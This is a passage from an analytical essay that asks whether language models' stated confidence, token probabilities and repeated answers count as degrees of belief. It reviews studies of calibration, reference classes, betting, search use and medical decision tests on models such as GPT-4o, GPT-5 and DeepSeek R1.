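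Keeling and Street's objection to counting repeated answers is more serious. Suppose a model gives the token "Fincher" a probability of 0.8 and one other token 0.2. It will name Fincher in 80 percent of conversations at a temperature of 1, in 94 percent at 0.5 and in 67 percent at 2. The user chooses the temperature, and that choice can't change what the model believes. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1 and sampling from all tokens, because those settings match training. They add that even with those settings, nobody has yet explained why the share of identical answers should equal a degree of belief.

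### Deriving a degree of belief from "yes" and "no"

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a definition that uses token probabilities. One asks the model "Is it the case that p?" and adds up the probabilities of all the ways to assent, such as "yes" and "indeed", and of all the ways to dissent. Then

degree of belief in p = assent ÷ (assent + dissent)

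This formula extends the earlier calculation with "true" and "false" to every wording of yes and no. It excludes all other replies, such as a refusal to discuss the topic.

Keeling and Street consider the same formula and reject it. Some of the replies it ignores, such as "probably" and "unsure", also express an attitude to the claim. It is unclear how to count them, because a 12 percent probability of saying "probably" combines the probability of the reply with the confidence the reply expresses. Rewording the question also changes the token probabilities, and there is no particular reason to treat one wording as the right one.

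Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out hedged replies. A model should say "I am certain" only if it believes the claim strongly, and we can check whether it follows this rule only if the definition of belief doesn't already include such phrases. Leaving them out is reasonable as long as hedged replies are rare. But suppose a model replies "that's doubtful" with a probability of 0.97, "yes" with 0.02 and "no" with 0.01. The formula counts only "yes" and "no", so it gives the model a 67 percent degree of belief in the claim, even though the model nearly always calls the claim doubtful.

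The formula can also mislead if the model simply gives its best guess. GPT-4o gave "red" a token probability of 99.7 percent when 50.3 percent of the marbles in a bag were red. If it answered "yes" with the same probability when asked whether a marble drawn from the bag was red, the formula would give a degree of belief of nearly 100 percent, although the prompt contained the true chance. The formula measures how likely a model is to say yes, which equals its degree of belief only if the model says yes in proportion to its belief. Training for correct answers discourages this. Hofweber and colleagues also limit their definition to beliefs revealed in answers, so it doesn't cover a model that lies.

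### Which models ought to be coherent

The same paper asks whether models are under any obligation to have coherent beliefs, and its answer depends on what makes something a belief. A belief is defective if it is false, but other mental states that represent the world don't share this standard. For example, someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it has not.

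Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model with only pretraining has no degrees of belief. Its internal states are good or bad depending on how well they help to predict text, so a false but simple picture of the world would be better than an accurate one if it predicted the text better. Such a model need not be coherent either. If its training text contradicts itself, contradictory answers may be what it ought to produce.

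Later training can make a model aim at truth by rewarding truthful answers. A camera, or training text that developers selected for its truth, could also do this. A model that aims at truth should have coherent degrees of belief, because any incoherent set can be replaced with a coherent one that has a lower (better) Brier score whatever the facts turn out to be.

The argument's weak point is how closely training aims at truth. Raters reward what they believe to be true, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, and they may also reward a confident tone. There is a stronger case that a model trained with a Brier penalty on its stated confidence meets the standard, since the penalty compares that number with the actual result. But the argument assumes that models represent the world, so it shows only which standard would apply to their beliefs if they had any.

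If a model trained for truthfulness contradicts itself, it is hard to tell whether it failed to be rational or accurately learned contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues propose training models on text with a known amount of contradiction, and report that in related experiments a model's probabilities seemed to track that amount. They take this largely as a sign that rational norms have an effect, though training on log loss alone would produce much the same result. So the Dutch books against recent models show that their stated probabilities are flawed, but not that the models lack beliefs, since people's beliefs are incoherent too.

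### The argument that language is a poor basis for numbers

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, defend a version of the imitation reading. In their view, a model learns from text how people express confidence, but not how often those people are right.

This is part of a wider argument that describing data in words destroys information that no model can recover. Suppose a question has m possible answers, and a text leaves η bits of uncertainty about which is right. Then any model that knows only the text has

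probability of error ≥ (η − 1) ÷ log₂(m − 1)

For example, a disease's prevalence could be any whole percentage from 0 to 100, and a text might narrow it down to 32 equally likely values. That leaves 5 bits of uncertainty, so a model guessing the prevalence from the text will be wrong at least 60 percent of the time, however large the model is.

The result is correct, but it limits accuracy, not calibration. A model that had only this text could pick one of the 32 values and state a confidence of about 3 percent, which would be calibrated. Text also often contains the exact figures, as published life tables do.

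The remark about confidence is a fair description of pretraining, but it is less convincing for models whose later training compares their stated confidence with graded answers. Vandeventer and colleagues regard such corrections as external. They recommend instead the Large Quantitative Model, which learns directly from numerical records such as an insurer's claims and has calibration built in. Yet in the version they describe, calibration comes from adjusting probabilities on held-out data and from conformal prediction, the two methods they call external when applied to a language model.

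All three list the company Duo Dimensio as an affiliation and say they have pursued this type of system in insurance and cybersecurity, so they appear to have a commercial interest in the conclusion. That is a reason to be careful with their comparison of the two types of model, though their point about pretraining doesn't depend on that comparison.

### The same 80 percent on two sets of questions

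The instrument reading avoids questions about minds, but it needs a reference class, as every frequency does. "About 80 percent of the answers given with this number are right" doesn't specify which answers to count. Suppose a model states 80 percent confidence in 200 answers about capital cities and 200 answers about the prevalence of diseases, with these invented results:

| Answers given at 80 percent | Number | Correct | Share correct |
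|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Prevalence of diseases | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Both together | 400 | 260 | 65% |

The stated confidence of 80 percent is calibrated for capital cities but 30 points too high for prevalence. An engineer who corrected it using all 400 answers would replace it with 65 percent, which is 15 points too low for capital cities and still 15 points too high for prevalence. The corrected figure would be right on average only for users who ask about both equally often. If nine in ten of these answers were about capital cities, the right figure would be 77 percent.

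Smaller classes raise the same problem. The model might be right about common diseases 70 percent of the time and about rare ones 30 percent. As with the woman with diabetes, no general rule determines which class to use. Thermometer makers deal with a similar problem by stating the conditions under which the instrument is accurate. Developers could likewise publish calibration results by subject, language and type of prompt. Users would then have to look up what "80 percent" means for their kind of question.

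In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2024) gave GPT-4o 187 questions about causes, such as whether a typical person would say that a certain wire caused a short circuit. When the model rated its confidence at 95 or more out of 100, it was right 80 percent of the time. They also gave it 250 arguments to judge as valid or invalid. It rated its confidence at 100 for every answer, but only between 62 and 70 percent were right. Ratings near 100 therefore went with different success rates on the two tasks, and the model was right less often on the task where its ratings were higher.

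All of this is consistent with a stated confidence being a degree of belief. A belief concerns a single claim and needs no reference class. Someone can be equally sure of two answers while being a worse judge of one subject than of the other.

### What a belief should do besides being reported

If a degree of belief is a real state, it should affect more than the sentence that states it. Someone who is 80 percent sure it will rain should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains, and has less reason to check the forecast than someone who is unsure. Changing the stakes should change what they do but not how likely they think rain is. A model that writes "80" only because people write that in similar sentences might not show any of these connections.

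Pawitan and Holmes looked for such connections in three models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2. They asked the models to rate their confidence, give fair betting odds and reconsider their answers. The odds were significantly related to the ratings only in GPT-4o. On the questions about causes, Mistral kept 13 percent of its answers after the prompt "Please think again carefully", but 98 percent when it had first rated its confidence and the prompt explained that such checks were routine. Pawitan and Holmes conclude that these models have no "internally coherent sense of confidence".

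Some of this behaviour has other explanations. GPT-4o probably misunderstood the betting format, since it often offered even odds and then kept nearly all of its answers. A request to think again is also some evidence of a mistake, because people seldom ask when they are satisfied with an answer. But that can hardly justify GPT-4 Turbo changing 98 percent of its wrong answers and 83 percent of its right ones on the arguments.

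### Stated probabilities and medical decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues reported a stricter test in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (February 2026). They asked whether a model's stated probabilities and its choices could both come from one rational agent. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four diagnosis tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. In one conversation, a model stated the probability that a patient had the condition. In another, it saw the same evidence and chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

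A rational agent with a degree of belief p chooses the action with the highest value of

p × value of the action if the patient is ill + (1 − p) × its value if the patient is healthy

The researchers didn't know what values a model might attach to the outcomes, but their test doesn't require knowing them. Whatever the values are, the patient's true condition should be related to the choice only through p, so among patients with the same stated probability, the choice should contain no further information about who is ill.

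Suppose a model states a 30 percent probability of a condition for each of 90 patients, and 27 of them have it. The stated probability is well calibrated. But the model diagnoses the condition in 30 of the patients, of whom 15 (half) have it, and rules it out in the other 60, of whom 12 (a fifth) have it. The model's diagnoses therefore used information that its stated probability did not reflect.

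All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, but by very different amounts. Yamin and colleagues measured how much better a statistical program could predict the model's choice if it knew the patient's true condition as well as the stated probability. The improvement was below 1 percent in four combinations and above 10 percent in six. The largest was 23 percent, for DeepSeek R1 on fever.

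The test rules out the simplest belief reading, on which the stated number is exactly the belief that guides a rational choice. The number could still be an imprecise report of that belief. Repeated answers to the same prompt had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If a model believes one patient's risk is 30 percent and another's is 40, but states 35 for both, its choices will contain information about risk that its stated numbers don't. A model might also be more cautious with some patients for reasons unrelated to the probability, such as their age.

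To allow for such reasons, the researchers also gave their program the clinical evidence. Adding the true condition still improved its predictions in 12 of the 16 combinations, though usually by less than before. They regard this as inconsistency that the evidence doesn't explain. But the models never saw the true condition, so it could not have helped a program that made full use of everything they saw, whether or not the models were rational. The remaining improvement therefore probably reflects the limits of the program.

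The models did better on a test of order. As the stated probability rises, a rational agent should become steadily more likely to diagnose the condition than to rule it out. Of the 16 combinations, all except Llama on diabetes showed no significant violation. More violations appeared when the option of declining was involved, but GPT-5 with high reasoning had none. These results are hard to explain if the stated probabilities are meaningless, because the models gave their probabilities and made their choices in separate conversations. But the results could also come from a more capable kind of imitation. In medical text, alarming symptoms appear with both high probabilities and positive diagnoses, so a model could reproduce both patterns without a belief that connects them.

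The researchers also told the models that a particular scoring rule would apply to their probabilities, which shouldn't change an honest report. For most models, the probabilities changed about as much as they did when the same prompt was repeated. The typical change was 6 to 7 points for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 22 for Llama. Telling the models to reason in a Bayesian way changed the probabilities more, by 14 and 27 points respectively.

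Yamin and colleagues stress that their tests can show that a stated probability isn't a degree of belief, but can't prove that it is one. A program that stated random probabilities and made random choices would pass the test of the patient's true condition, because its choices would contain no information about that condition.

### Bets, searches and challenges

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, first released in November 2025) compares the confidence of seven models with their behaviour in three situations outside medicine. The models include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three open models, one of which is Llama 3.1 8B.

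In the betting test, a model was given a question from the forecasting site Metaculus and stated its confidence that an event would happen. It then saw the market's probability and had 100 dollars to bet, with instructions to follow its own beliefs. If its confidence is 80 percent and the market's probability is 60 percent, it should bet on the event. It should bet all 100 dollars to maximise its expected money. To maximise the expected logarithm of its money, which penalises large losses, it should bet a fraction (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) of the money, or 50 dollars.

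The models' bets matched their stated confidence at most 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models' bets often matched it less than half the time. Most of them could do the task in principle, since six of the seven always chose the right side when the bet was on a fair coin.

A sensible forecaster might also treat the market's probability as evidence and move towards it. Moving from 80 percent to 65 would justify a smaller bet but not a bet on the other side. If a model ended up very close to the market's 60 percent, small random variations could make it switch sides, but they probably don't explain a model switching more than half the time. At least for these questions, the measured confidence did not guide the bets.

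The second situation was a trivia quiz in which the model could use a search tool. The prompt described the tool as reliable and told the model to use it only if it was unsure. Pal and colleagues scored models from −1 to +1 on whether they searched less often as their confidence rose, without assuming a correct confidence threshold for searching. Most scores were moderately positive, but Mistral's stated confidence had almost no relation to its searches. The earlier abstention study of GPT-4o found a similarly partial link.

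In the third situation, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A model with stable beliefs should give up weakly held answers more readily than strongly held ones. On average, the models were moderately more likely to keep the answers in which they had more confidence. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this best, while the two Gemini models did no better than the small open ones. The paper's summary emphasises the reverse behaviour, defending low-confidence answers and abandoning high-confidence ones, but this happened only in some cases. The researchers measured confidence by token probabilities and repeated answers, so the result is not direct evidence about stated confidence.

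Better-calibrated models did not reliably act more in line with their confidence. The correlation between calibration and agreement with behaviour averaged only 0.17 across the seven models, which are too few for a precise estimate. Calibration and agreement with behaviour also diverge across ways of measuring confidence.

| Measure of confidence | Average ECE | Average agreement with behaviour (−1 to +1) |
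|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.428 | 0.472 |
| Stated confidence | 0.127 | 0.361 |
| Repeated answers | 0.117 | 0.614 |

Stated confidence was far better calibrated than token probability but agreed less with what the models did. Evidently, a confidence measure can be fairly well calibrated and still predict behaviour poorly. The rows are only roughly comparable, because the researchers used repeated answers only with the open models in the test with challenges.

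Pal and colleagues offer two explanations for why a model's measured confidence disagrees with its behaviour, and think both are probably partly right. The methods may fail to measure the belief the model acts on, or the model may have no fixed confidence and form a new one for each task. A better method could remove the disagreement only in the first case. The results can't distinguish between the explanations because both would produce this disagreement.

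When the open models had to add a percentage to their first answer, the agreement between their later reactions to a challenge and the confidence measured by repeated answers rose by 0.19 on the same scale. The agreement between those reactions and token probabilities hardly changed. Perhaps the percentage stayed in the conversation and influenced what the models wrote next, much as Mistral stopped changing its answers once it had rated its confidence. If so, stating a number can make a model's behaviour more consistent, and a test that asks for a model's confidence and observes its behaviour in the same conversation will overstate how well the two agree.
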